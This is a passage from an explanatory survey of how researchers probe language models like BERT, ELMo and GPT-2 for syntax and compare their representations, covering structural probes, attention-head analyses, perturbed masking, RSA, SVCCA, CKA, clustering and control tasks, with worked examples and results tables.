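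The rank of $B$ limits how many dimensions the transformed vectors can use. Accuracy stopped improving once $B$ had 64 or 128 rows, although BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 dimensions. The three models needed roughly the same number of rows. If the tree information that this probe extracts fits into so few dimensions, most of the space is free for other information. Using 64 dimensions is still common. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), for example, uses 64 and scores each of 42 dependency relations separately.

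Hewitt and Manning hypothesized that a single linear transformation of the word vectors makes the distance between every pair of words match their distance in the syntax tree. They did not claim to have built the best parser, and expected that a deep network trained on the same vectors would do better.

### A parser with the same matrix

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, saw no clear reason for inventing a new way of extracting syntax when parsing research already had several. They kept the matrix $B$ and changed only the training loss, using that of a simple parser, the structured perceptron:

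$$\sum_{(i,j) \in \text{correct tree}} d_B(h_i, h_j) \; - \; \min_{t'} \sum_{(i,j) \in t'} d_B(h_i, h_j).$$

The second term is the total length of the minimum spanning tree. In the four-word example, this loss is already zero because the minimum spanning tree is the correct tree. The structural probe would keep training to bring 1.53 closer to 2, but the parser only has to place linked words near each other and other words far apart, and the exact distances don't matter.

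Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained a structural probe and a parser on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. When the team recalculated the distances from the trees each method predicted, the average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour.

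The UUAS changed by 11 points without any change to BERT, which is a good reason not to treat it as a measurement of BERT alone. The result counts less against Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis, which was about distances between all pairs of words, because the parser's loss does not test that hypothesis. Hall Maudslay and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody had shown why those distances matter more than the links. They tentatively recommend UUAS because researchers understand it better.

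### Nonsense sentences

In "Obama often receives Netanyahu", a probe might link "receives" to "Netanyahu" because people are the sort of thing one receives, without using any information about syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tried to remove such clues from word meaning. In the test sentences of an English treebank, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with made-up words wherever they had one of the same grammatical form. The made-up words look like English and have regular endings, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", and the correct trees stay the same. A probe that relies only on syntax should do equally well on both versions.

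Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on grammatical but meaningless ones, where all the probes did worse. They used the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa (a BERT trained for longer on more text) and GPT-2 (a model that predicts the next word). With the perceptron loss, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. All three still scored above the baselines, and BERT scored 20.4 points above the best comparison that used static word vectors and positions.

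The structural probe performed worse. The main baseline ignores the words and always predicts the typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline in distance correlation shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 (53%), and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017 (77%). GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 achieved by linking each word to the next.

The experiment shows that probe scores on ordinary text mix syntax with meaning, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that BERT lacks syntax. Part of the drop may come from the probes, which were trained on sentences where meaning was a useful clue. There were too few made-up words to train new probes. The made-up words may also have disrupted the models themselves, since BERT splits words missing from its vocabulary into fragments. I think the remaining lead of 20.4 points is hard to explain by static word meaning.

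They also point out how little these probes have to get right. Without labels and directions, five words can form only 125 trees, and some of those are far more common than others. Adding directions and the treebank's 36 relation labels raises the number to just over a billion.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, ran more controlled tests on BERT-large and two newer models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes tended to link nearby words. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separating the subject from its verb by three words cut accuracy on that link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For words ten levels deep in the tree, a trained probe did about as badly as the raw vectors. Other nouns between subject and verb also caused errors. Word predictability made little difference,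 which suggests that nonsense is less of a problem for these probes than long or deeply nested sentences. Overall, the probes still recovered links far more accurately than the raw vectors or word order did.

### Syntax in attention weights

An attention head computes a weight for every pair of words in a sentence. For word $i$, the weight on word $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^{\top} k_j)}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i^{\top} k_l)},$$

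where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are two linear transformations of the words' vectors. The weights for each word add up to 1 and determine how much each other word contributes to its next vector. These weights already describe relations between words, so researchers could compare them with dependencies directly.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested whether the 144 attention heads of BERT-base capture syntactic dependencies. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the attention head's prediction and checked whether a dependency connected the two. For each type of dependency, the baseline predicts the word at whichever fixed distance works best, such as the next word.

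| Relation | Best attention head, accuracy in % | Best fixed distance, accuracy in % |
|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner to its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive to its noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

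A different head is best for almost every relation, and no head is good at syntax as a whole. Choosing the best of 144 heads could produce some high scores by luck. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) made the same kind of selection from the 384 heads of BERT-large and from a copy with random weights, which provides a check. Luck clearly does not explain the results for direct objects, where the best trained head scored 86.4%, the best random head 12.9%, and a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance 40.5%.

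Htut and colleagues also tried to build a complete tree from each head. They treated the attention weights as the strengths of possible links and computed the maximum spanning tree, which has the largest total weight. The resulting trees were only slightly better than a baseline that links each word to the next, even though the algorithm was given the correct root and the baseline was not. They concluded that BERT has heads for particular relations but no head that parses whole sentences.

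One reason may be that heads respond to more than syntax. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) argues that a large weight can reflect coreference or similar meanings, and the spanning tree then includes that link as if it were a dependency. A large weight may also mean very little. Clark and colleagues found that in layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention went to the marker that separates pieces of text. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, most words other than nouns attend to this marker. Changing that weight hardly affected BERT's output, so Clark and colleagues suspect that heads attend to the marker when their usual function doesn't apply.

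Syntax could still be spread over many heads. To test this, Clark and colleagues did train a probe, which combines all the heads in both directions:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k \alpha^{k}_{ij} + u_k \alpha^{k}_{ji}\Big).$$

Here $p(i \mid j)$ is the probability that word $j$ depends on word $i$, and the probe learns only the 288 numbers $w_k$ and $u_k$. It found the correct word 61% of the time. When the weights could also vary with the static GloVe vectors of the two words, accuracy rose to 77%. This larger probe reached only 30% with attention from a BERT whose weights were mostly random. A small network given GloVe vectors and word distances, but no information from BERT, reached 58%, so attention adds substantial information about syntax. Clark and colleagues compared their 77% with the structural probe's UUAS of 80 and suggested that BERT's vectors contain little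 more syntactic information than its attention. They acknowledged that the scores are not directly comparable, since only theirs counts the direction of each link.

### Perturbed masking

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, relied on the task BERT was trained for, predicting hidden words. To measure how much "Obama" matters to "receives" in the running example, their method takes three steps:

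1. Hide "receives" and record the vector that BERT computes at its position.
2. Hide "Obama" as well and record the vector at the position of "receives" again.
3. Measure the distance between the two vectors.

For words $x_i$ and $x_j$ in a sentence $x$, the impact of $x_j$ on $x_i$ is

$$f(x_i, x_j) = \lVert H(x \setminus \{x_i\})_i - H(x \setminus \{x_i, x_j\})_i \rVert,$$

where $H(\cdot)_i$ is BERT's vector at position $i$ and the words after the backslash are hidden. An eight-word sentence has 56 such values, one for each ordered pair. BERT has to process 36 versions of the sentence to produce them, eight with one word hidden and 28 with two.

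Wu and colleagues then compared two parsing algorithms for finding the tree with the greatest total impact, using the same values for both. Eisner's algorithm allows only trees whose links do not cross when drawn above the sentence, and most English sentences have such trees. The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm, which Htut and colleagues used on attention, also allows links to cross. The scores below are the percentages of words attached to the correct word, with direction counted. All the methods received the correct root.

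| Method | Sentences under 10 words | General test set |
|---|---|---|
| Each word depends on the next | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| BERT with random weights | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| BERT, Chu-Liu/Edmonds | 51.5 | 33.2 |
| BERT, Eisner | 58.6 | 41.7 |

The choice of algorithm matters more here than BERT's advantage over the simple chain. On the general test set, BERT beats the chain by 6.7 points with Eisner's algorithm but loses to it by 1.8 with the other algorithm. Eisner's algorithm bans crossing links, a constraint the researchers supplied that reflects a fact about English. The random BERT shows that this constraint cannot produce good trees on its own, but it corrects many errors in the impact values. Any spanning-tree algorithm also returns a complete tree, even if its input doesn't contain one.

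BERT scores better when direction is ignored, with 52.1% of links correct against 39.9% for the chain. Some disagreements about direction are matters of convention. In "It closed on Sunday", the method makes "on" the main word of "on Sunday", while the treebank has "Sunday", and linguists have used both analyses.

These methods do not train a classifier, so they avoid the main worry about the structural probe, which is that it could learn the task by itself. They still rely on human syntax. Clark and colleagues needed labelled sentences to find the best head for each relation, and both tree-building methods were given the correct root. Low scores are harder to interpret than with a probe, because nothing adapts the output to the treebank's conventions. Wu and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound and suggest that BERT may have developed a useful syntax that differs from the linguists'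 version.

They tested this by giving BERT's trees to a system that judges opinions about particular features of a product or restaurant. On restaurant reviews, the system's accuracy was 81.2% with BERT's trees, 81.0% with trees from a standard parser, and 81.1% with only the positions of the words, so the test gives little evidence on whether either kind of tree helps. Buder-Gröndahl (2024), in *What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, compared the structures from perturbed masking with a standard dependency scheme and found several major differences that correspond to nothing in linguistic theory. He questions whether human grammar is the right model for interpreting BERT.

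## Comparing representations without labels

Linguists devised parts of speech and dependency trees, and a probe can only test for categories that someone has chosen. Researchers can also compare two sets of vectors directly. They run the same words through two models, or record two layers of one model, and measure how alike the results are. This requires no labels, but researchers must define "alike". They can't simply compare the vectors neuron by neuron, because neuron 5 of ELMo has no particular connection to neuron 5 of BERT, and the two models may have different numbers of neurons.

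### Tables of pairwise similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this mismatch by first comparing words within each model. Neuroscientists developed it to test computational models against brain activity. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe it as characterising a representation by the distances between its responses to a set of stimuli. For language models, the stimuli are words or sentences:

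1. Run the same $n$ words, in the same sentences, through both models and record their vectors.
2. Within each model, compute how dissimilar each pair of words is. This gives one table per model, with $n$ rows and $n$ columns.
3. Correlate the entries of the two tables.

Two models score highly if the same pairs of words have similar representations in both, regardless of what their individual neurons do. Studies differ in how they calculate the dissimilarities in each model's table. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment*, which compares image models with brain scans, uses 1 minus the correlation between two vectors, then compares the rankings of the dissimilarities in the two tables. Other studies use ordinary distances between vectors.

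### Canonical correlation

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, started from the neurons instead of the words. They treated a neuron as the list of its values over a whole dataset, and a layer as all the patterns one can make by adding up its neurons in different proportions. Their method compares two layers in three steps:

1. In each layer, find the directions along which the vectors vary most, and keep enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. The rest is mostly noise.
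2. Find the weighted sum of directions in one layer and the weighted sum in the other that correlate most strongly. Then find the next best pair, uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and continue until one layer runs out of directions.
3. Average the correlations $\rho_i$ of these pairs. The average is 1 if each pair matches perfectly.

Step 2 is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from the 1930s. A later variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to the pairs of directions that account for more of the layer's representation.

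Raghu and colleagues considered it an advantage that SVCCA "has no preference for representations that are neuron (axes) aligned". In an image classifier, they reduced a layer of 512 neurons to its 25 best directions and kept nearly all the accuracy. Keeping 100 neurons gave lower accuracy than keeping the best 20 directions, which suggests that each of those directions was spread over at least five neurons on average.

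CCA also ignores stretching and any other linear transformation that can be undone. This seems reasonable, because the next layer's weights could undo the transformation and leave the model's output unchanged. But Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a measure that ignores all these transformations cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are examples. On 500 words, for instance, plain CCA could give two models with 768 neurons per layer a perfect score even if their vectors were random.

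They also argued that the amount of variation along a direction is informative, because networks trained from different starting weights tend to agree on the directions with the most variation. CCA ignores this amount, so it gives two networks that agree only on those directions the same score as two that agree only on directions with little variation.

### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Let $X$ be a table with one row per word and one column per neuron of one layer, and $Y$ the same for the other layer. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

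$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator compares every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1.

The same number comes from comparing words instead of neurons, because

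$$\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top} YY^{\top}).$$

$XX^{\top}$ holds the dot product of every pair of words in one layer, and $YY^{\top}$ holds the same for the other layer. CKA is therefore closely related to RSA. According to *The Confidence Score* (2026), the two are equivalent if one centres the RSA tables and compares them by cosine similarity.

Rotating a representation or scaling all its directions equally doesn't change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does. Kornblith and colleagues report that CKA could match the corresponding layers of networks trained from different starting weights, which earlier measures failed to do.

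### A rotation that CKA and probes miss

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Neuron 1 encodes grammatical number, with −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Neuron 2 encodes whether the word refers to a living thing. Rotating the space by 45 degrees gives a second version of the layer:

| Word | Original neuron 1 | Original neuron 2 | Rotated neuron 1 | Rotated neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
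| table | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| dogs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| tables | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |

In the original version, neuron 1 alone distinguishes singular from plural. In the rotated version, neuron 1 has the same value for "table" and "dogs", and neuron 2 has the same value for "dog" and "tables", so both neurons are needed to tell singular from plural.

The columns already average zero. $X^{\top}X$ has two 4s on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so its norm is $\sqrt{32}$, and $Y^{\top}Y$ is identical. The four entries of $Y^{\top}X$ are all 2.83 or −2.83, and their squares sum to 32. Linear CKA is therefore $32 / (\sqrt{32} \times \sqrt{32}) = 1$.

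A linear probe does equally well on both versions. On the original it can use the weights (1, 0), and on the rotated one it can use (0.71, 0.71), which gives every word exactly the same score as before. The same conversion works for any linear probe and any rotation. CCA also gives 1, as does RSA with ordinary distances. (RSA based on correlations between vectors can change under rotation, because the correlation subtracts each vector's average over its neurons.)

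Switching off neuron 1 by setting it to zero removes only number in the original version, but in the rotated version it damages both properties and makes "dog" and "tables" identical.

Suppose instead that the second version multiplies the original neuron 1 by 3 and leaves neuron 2 alone. Number is still in one neuron, and a probe can still read it perfectly, but CKA falls to 0.78. CKA therefore changes when the property stays in the same neuron, but not after the earlier change, which spread the property out.

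### How the training task shapes the layers

Within these limits, similarity measures can help answer questions that are hard to answer with probes. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, studied how the training task affects a model's layers. They trained six-layer transformers on translation, predicting the next word, and predicting hidden words as BERT does. The models had the same design, data and starting weights. For translation, they analysed only the encoder. They used PWCCA to compare the layers on more than 100,000 word occurrences, far more than the 512 neurons in each layer.

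Models trained on different tasks differed much more than models trained on the same task from different starting weights. The translation and hidden-word models were closer to each other than to the next-word model. Voita and colleagues suggest this is because both use the whole sentence as context and have to retain information about the current word, either to translate it or to restore it.

PWCCA measures how much two layers differ but does not identify what changed, so Voita and colleagues looked at nearest neighbours. They mixed 1,000 occurrences of a word, such as "is", with 9,000 occurrences of similar words, such as "are" and "was". They then measured what share of the vectors closest to an "is" also came from an "is". This share fell towards the top layers in the next-word model and fell much less in the translation model. In the hidden-word model, it fell at first and recovered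 in the top layers, and an estimate based on mutual information showed the same pattern.

They interpreted the hidden-word pattern as two stages, in which the model first adds context and loses some information about the identity of the current word, then reconstructs the word it has to predict. When they instead checked whether neighbours shared a supertag, agreement in this model declined in the higher layers. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation for the drop in probe scores near the top of BERT. The next-word model first gained information about the part of the supertag that concerns earlier words, then lost it as it gained information about later words.

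Voita and colleagues measured a word's influence by stopping the other words from attending to it at one layer and measuring how much their vectors changed. Rare words generally had more influence than common ones, and in the first layer of the translation model their influence was extreme. This extreme effect disappeared when the model was trained with 10% of its input words replaced at random, so it was probably a form of overfitting.

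Voita and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why training to predict hidden words had produced better general-purpose vectors than training to predict the next word. They suggested that a next-word model discards information about the current word and the words before it, and has no access to the words after it, so it represents neither the past nor the future well. They did not test this explanation on other tasks, and most later large language models train on next-word prediction.

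### Similar layers with different neurons

In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020; not the Wu who proposed perturbed masking) compared models with much less in common. They ran versions of ELMo, BERT, GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet, a transformer trained to predict words in varying orders, on sentences from the Penn Treebank. Besides SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA, they used a measure that pairs each neuron with its most correlated neuron in the other layer and averages the correlations.

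CKA showed fairly strong similarities between different models. The neuron measure showed strong similarities between layers of the same model but very weak ones between models. Wu and colleagues concluded that different architectures can have similar representations but different individual neurons. The rotation example shows a mild form of this pattern, since CKA is 1 but each original neuron's best match in the rotated version has a correlation of only 0.71. A further measure predicted each neuron from all the neurons in the other layer and gave the highest similarities between models. This suggests that a single neuron in one model often corresponds to a combination of neurons in another.

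Part of the similarity between models may come from the input. The lower layers were the most alike, and Wu and colleagues point out that these are closest to the words, which are the same for every model. Shared training data may also make models of one family similar. But even with random weights, two GPT-2 models or two XLNet models resembled each other more than they resembled models of the other family, so some of the similarity comes from the design alone. The training task matters too, since a version of ELMo built from transformer layers was closer to GPT than to BERT or XLNet.

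Wu and colleagues also tried to measure how localised each layer's information is by taking the layer's average neuron-level similarity to all other layers and subtracting its average SVCCA similarity. This score mostly rose from lower to higher layers. They reasoned that neurons in different layers are unlikely to match unless each holds something specific. The evidence is indirect because the score doesn't measure any particular property. The score is also only useful for comparing layers, since it subtracts one kind of similarity from another.

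Fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, lowered the score in the top layers. These layers also changed most as measured by CKA. Wu and colleagues then froze the bottom layers during fine-tuning and got comparable performance in less time.

### Later criticism of CKA

A 2025 survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, describes CKA as one of the most widely used ways of comparing networks. Researchers have found several ways in which CKA scores can be misleading.

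*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) examines methods that use CKA to determine whether one language model derives from another. It finds that CKA can greatly overestimate similarity when there are few samples and many dimensions. Random vectors show why. If two models assign every word a vector of $d$ independent random numbers, they have nothing in common, but linear CKA on $n$ words is roughly

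$$\frac{d}{n + d}.$$

For two models that assign unrelated random vectors of 768 dimensions to the same words, CKA is about 0.88 with 100 words and 0.07 with 10,000. When the number of dimensions is large, any two random vectors are almost at right angles, so both models produce nearly the same table of dot products, with large values on the diagonal and values close to zero elsewhere. CKA avoids the breakdown that Kornblith and colleagues proved for CCA, but it still needs many examples or a corrected estimate. The 2025 survey lists an unbiased version among the variants of CKA.

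*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which inflates the result because some pairs score well by chance. It corrects for both model width and depth by calibrating scores against a null distribution, the scores expected if the models were unrelated.

CKA can also be too low. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can push linear CKA towards zero. In the two-neuron layer, replacing the number neuron with nine copies of itself has the same effect as multiplying it by 3, so CKA is again 0.78. In a layer of 768 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, adding more and more copies of one neuron would lower CKA to about 0.04, although the layer would still contain all the original information.

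*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two models can agree on the order of all distances between words and still get a low CKA score, because CKA also depends on the sizes of the distances. Such models would pass a test that compares only each word's nearest neighbours. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of forgetting during fine-tuning, describes a version of CKA that combines the two approaches by counting only pairs of examples that are near neighbours in both models.

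*No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that a high CKA between two layers shows that they have similar geometry, but not that one merely copies the other. It is sensible to check a result with more than one measure. A neuroscience study, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), repeated its RSA with unbiased CKA. The results correlated at 0.91 and the main pattern held, but CKA gave higher scores in one brain area and lower ones in another. None of these corrections helps with the rotation example, where CKA is 1 because the two versions do have the same geometry.

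### Clusters and the limits of predefined properties

Similarity measures need no labels, but they don't show what two layers have in common. Probes can only find properties chosen in advance. Clustering groups nearby vectors, and people then work out what the vectors in each group share.

Plain clustering has its own weakness, according to Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*. The clusters tend to follow whatever varies most in the vectors, often word identity or word sense, and researchers have little control over this. Michael and colleagues therefore combined clustering with probing. Their probe learns a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase is a name, but has to answer through one of $N$ unlabelled classes:

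$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{W_i x}\Big) = \frac{\sum_i e^{W_i x}}{1 + \sum_i e^{W_i x}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $W_i x$ is the score of class $i$ for the input $x$. Suppose three classes have scores 2, −1 and −3. The exponentials of these scores add up to 7.81, so the probability of "yes" is $7.81/8.81$, or 0.89, and the phrase goes into the first class, which has the highest score. The training labels don't specify which class a phrase belongs to. Two extra terms in the loss favor using many classes overall but assigning each phrase clearly to one.

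Michael and colleagues used 32 classes and compared the result with standard categories. The scores below are F1 for names and other entities. A score is high if a category's members are grouped together and apart from everything else.

| Standard category | ELMo | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Date | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Percentage | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Organisation | 0.35 | 0.54 |
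| Event | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

ELMo separates people clearly, while BERT tends to group them with countries and nationalities. Both models also distinguish numbers up to about seven from larger ones, which the standard categories do not. For semantic roles, they split the standard categories for the main participants of a verb into many smaller ones, which makes sense because the meaning of those categories depends on the verb.

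The overall F1 for semantic roles was 0.24 for both models, slightly below the 0.26 from BERT's input vectors, which produced only about three classes of useful size. F1 is a poor guide here because it measures agreement with standard categories, so a model can score lower for making finer distinctions. Michael and colleagues say their test has high specificity but low power. If a familiar category appears without labels, it is probably prominent in the vectors, but a category that does not appear may still be there. In a preliminary comparison on BERT-large, an ordinary probe trained on the entity labels reached an F1 of 0.87, against 0.48 for their method. Their method also still requires someone to choose the yes-or-no question and supply its labels.

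Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, also did without predefined categories, which they argued give a narrow view of what a model has learned and may reflect the biases of the people who selected them. They took about 210,000 word occurrences from news text and clustered their BERT-base vectors at each layer. Each vector starts as its own cluster, and the method repeatedly merges the two clusters that add the least within-cluster variation when combined, until 1,000 remain. Three annotators then examined 279 clusters from the top layer and found a meaning in 243 of them (87%).

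Many of these clusters were finer than any standard tag. Decimal numbers formed two neighbouring clusters, one for percentages and one for sums of money, although a part-of-speech tagger labels them all as numbers. BERT also separated land, sea and flying animals. One cluster grouped mothers and aunts with housekeepers and nannies, even where the sentence did not indicate anyone's sex.

Dalvi and colleagues then compared all 1,000 top-layer clusters with existing categories, counting a match if at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same label. Part-of-speech tags matched 30% of the clusters, and capitalisation patterns matched 23%. Merging the tags into nine broad classes raised their match to 50%. A probe for parts of speech would therefore succeed on BERT without showing how BERT subdivides those parts of speech.

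The layer comparison, which used automatic labels, further complicates the pipeline account. Clusters that matched parts of speech, phrases, supertags and semantic tags were most common in the middle and higher layers. Clusters that matched WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, were most common at the input and declined after the middle layers, so some kinds of word meaning are easiest to see before the model uses any context.

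The choice of words probably influenced which concepts appeared. To limit the computation, Dalvi and colleagues left out function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. This favours names and other rare words, and may be one reason why 152 of the annotators' 174 labels were semantic and only one was syntactic. The figure of 87% is also hard to judge on its own, because static vectors group related words too, and people are good at finding something that a list of similar words has in common. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) nevertheless uses the same procedure to find concepts that explain a model's predictions.

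## Whether a high score reflects the model or the probe

Belinkov opens his discussion of baselines by asking whether an invented probe score of 87.8% is high or low. One way to judge is to compare it with the score of a dictionary lookup, which ignores the model and labels words from the training data alone. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, found that a lookup gets 86% of English parts of speech right, but only 72% of Marathi ones. For the type of dependency between two linked words, it is right 68% of the time in English and 58% in Turkish. A probe score of 87.8% would therefore be unimpressive for English parts of speech and very good for Turkish dependencies.

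Belinkov lists other reference points for a probe's score. Some researchers compare it with the score from always guessing the most common answer, or from a probe on static word vectors, which shows how much of the score requires no context. Others compare it with an upper bound, such as human performance, the best published system, or a network trained directly to predict the property. None of these comparisons separates what the model learned from what the probe learned.

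### Probes on untrained networks

One approach is to probe a network with the same design but random weights. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, did this as part of a comparison of training tasks. They trained LSTMs on the same kind of text to predict words, translate English into German, produce a neighbouring sentence, or reproduce the input. They then trained probes with a hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict either 45 part-of-speech tags or 1,327 supertags, varying the number of labelled sentences the probes trained on.

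The table gives accuracy in per cent for layer 1 of an untrained LSTM and layer 1 of a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. The lookup gives each word its most frequent tag.

| Property | Labelled data used | Lookup | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | all | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
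| Supertag | all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe learns from all the labelled data, training the network adds only 3 points to part-of-speech accuracy. When the probe learns from 1% of the data, training the network adds 20 points, and the untrained network scores below the lookup.

An untrained LSTM still combines each word with its neighbours in the same way every time, so its vectors keep a good deal of information about nearby words, although in a scrambled form. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with enough training examples memorises which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word from about 1,000 candidates. Untrained networks did better than all the trained ones. The trained networks therefore can't be better at tagging because they preserve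 the neighbouring words better.

The amount of data used to train the probe can change which network scores higher. On layer 1, an autoencoder trained to copy 63 million sentences scored 91.8% for parts of speech with all the labelled data, below the untrained network's 93.7%. With 1% of the data, the autoencoder scored 80.1% and the untrained network 74.5%. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons could conclude that copying sentences teaches a network about parts of speech, or that it doesn't, depending on which comparison it reported.

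Zhang and Bowman's results also complicate the earlier comparisons of layers. In translation encoders, part-of-speech probes usually did best on layer 1, which suggested that training places this information low in the network. But the untrained LSTM showed the same pattern, scoring 93.7% on layer 1 and 90.5% on layer 2, so at least part of the pattern probably comes from the design of LSTMs. The comparison of training tasks was more robust. A bidirectional language model trained on 1 million sentences beat a translation encoder trained on 5 million, 96.4% to 96.0%, and the gap was wider when the probes were trained on less data.

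### Control tasks

An untrained network shows what a probe can do with a different set of vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much a probe could memorise from the trained model's own vectors. They kept the vectors and changed the labels:

1. For each word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, making common tags more likely.
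2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same vectors with these labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real labels.

"Receives" might always count as a preposition, for example, and "capital" as a verb. Learning the label of "receives" doesn't help with "meets", so the probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise its label separately. For test words that never occurred in training, it can only guess. Hewitt and Liang call the result selectivity:

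$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They built a second control task for dependencies. In the real task, the probe has to find the word that a given word depends on. The control task links each word type to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, chosen at random once per type. The simplest probe here is bilinear, meaning that it scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a single matrix.

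The table shows results on layer 1 of ELMo, in per cent.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
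| Dependencies | Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On parts of speech, a hidden layer of 1,000 units raises accuracy by 0.1 points but the ability to memorise by more than 20. Cutting the layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real task. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the usual probes were far larger than necessary. The most popular way of restraining probes was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but it did not reliably make multilayer probes more selective. Training on fewer sentences worked for parts of speech but greatly reduced accuracy on dependencies.

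For dependencies, the choice between probes is less clear. The larger probes are more accurate by 3 to 5 points, and Hewitt and Liang accept that some information about syntax trees may be out of reach of a bilinear probe. (Their text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in their table that value belongs to the version with dropout.)

They also found that the two kinds of probe make different mistakes. The probe with a hidden layer was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But it often labelled the "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, perhaps because the probe itself combined the plural ending with the sign of a name. If so, the probe created a distinction that the model may not make.

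### The two layers of ELMo

Hewitt and Liang then returned to the comparison of ELMo's layers, where layer 1 usually scores slightly higher on parts of speech. The first row below is for an untrained LSTM run on ELMo's trained input vectors.

| Vectors | Linear probe, accuracy | Linear probe, selectivity | Hidden-layer probe, accuracy | Hidden-layer probe, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
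| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

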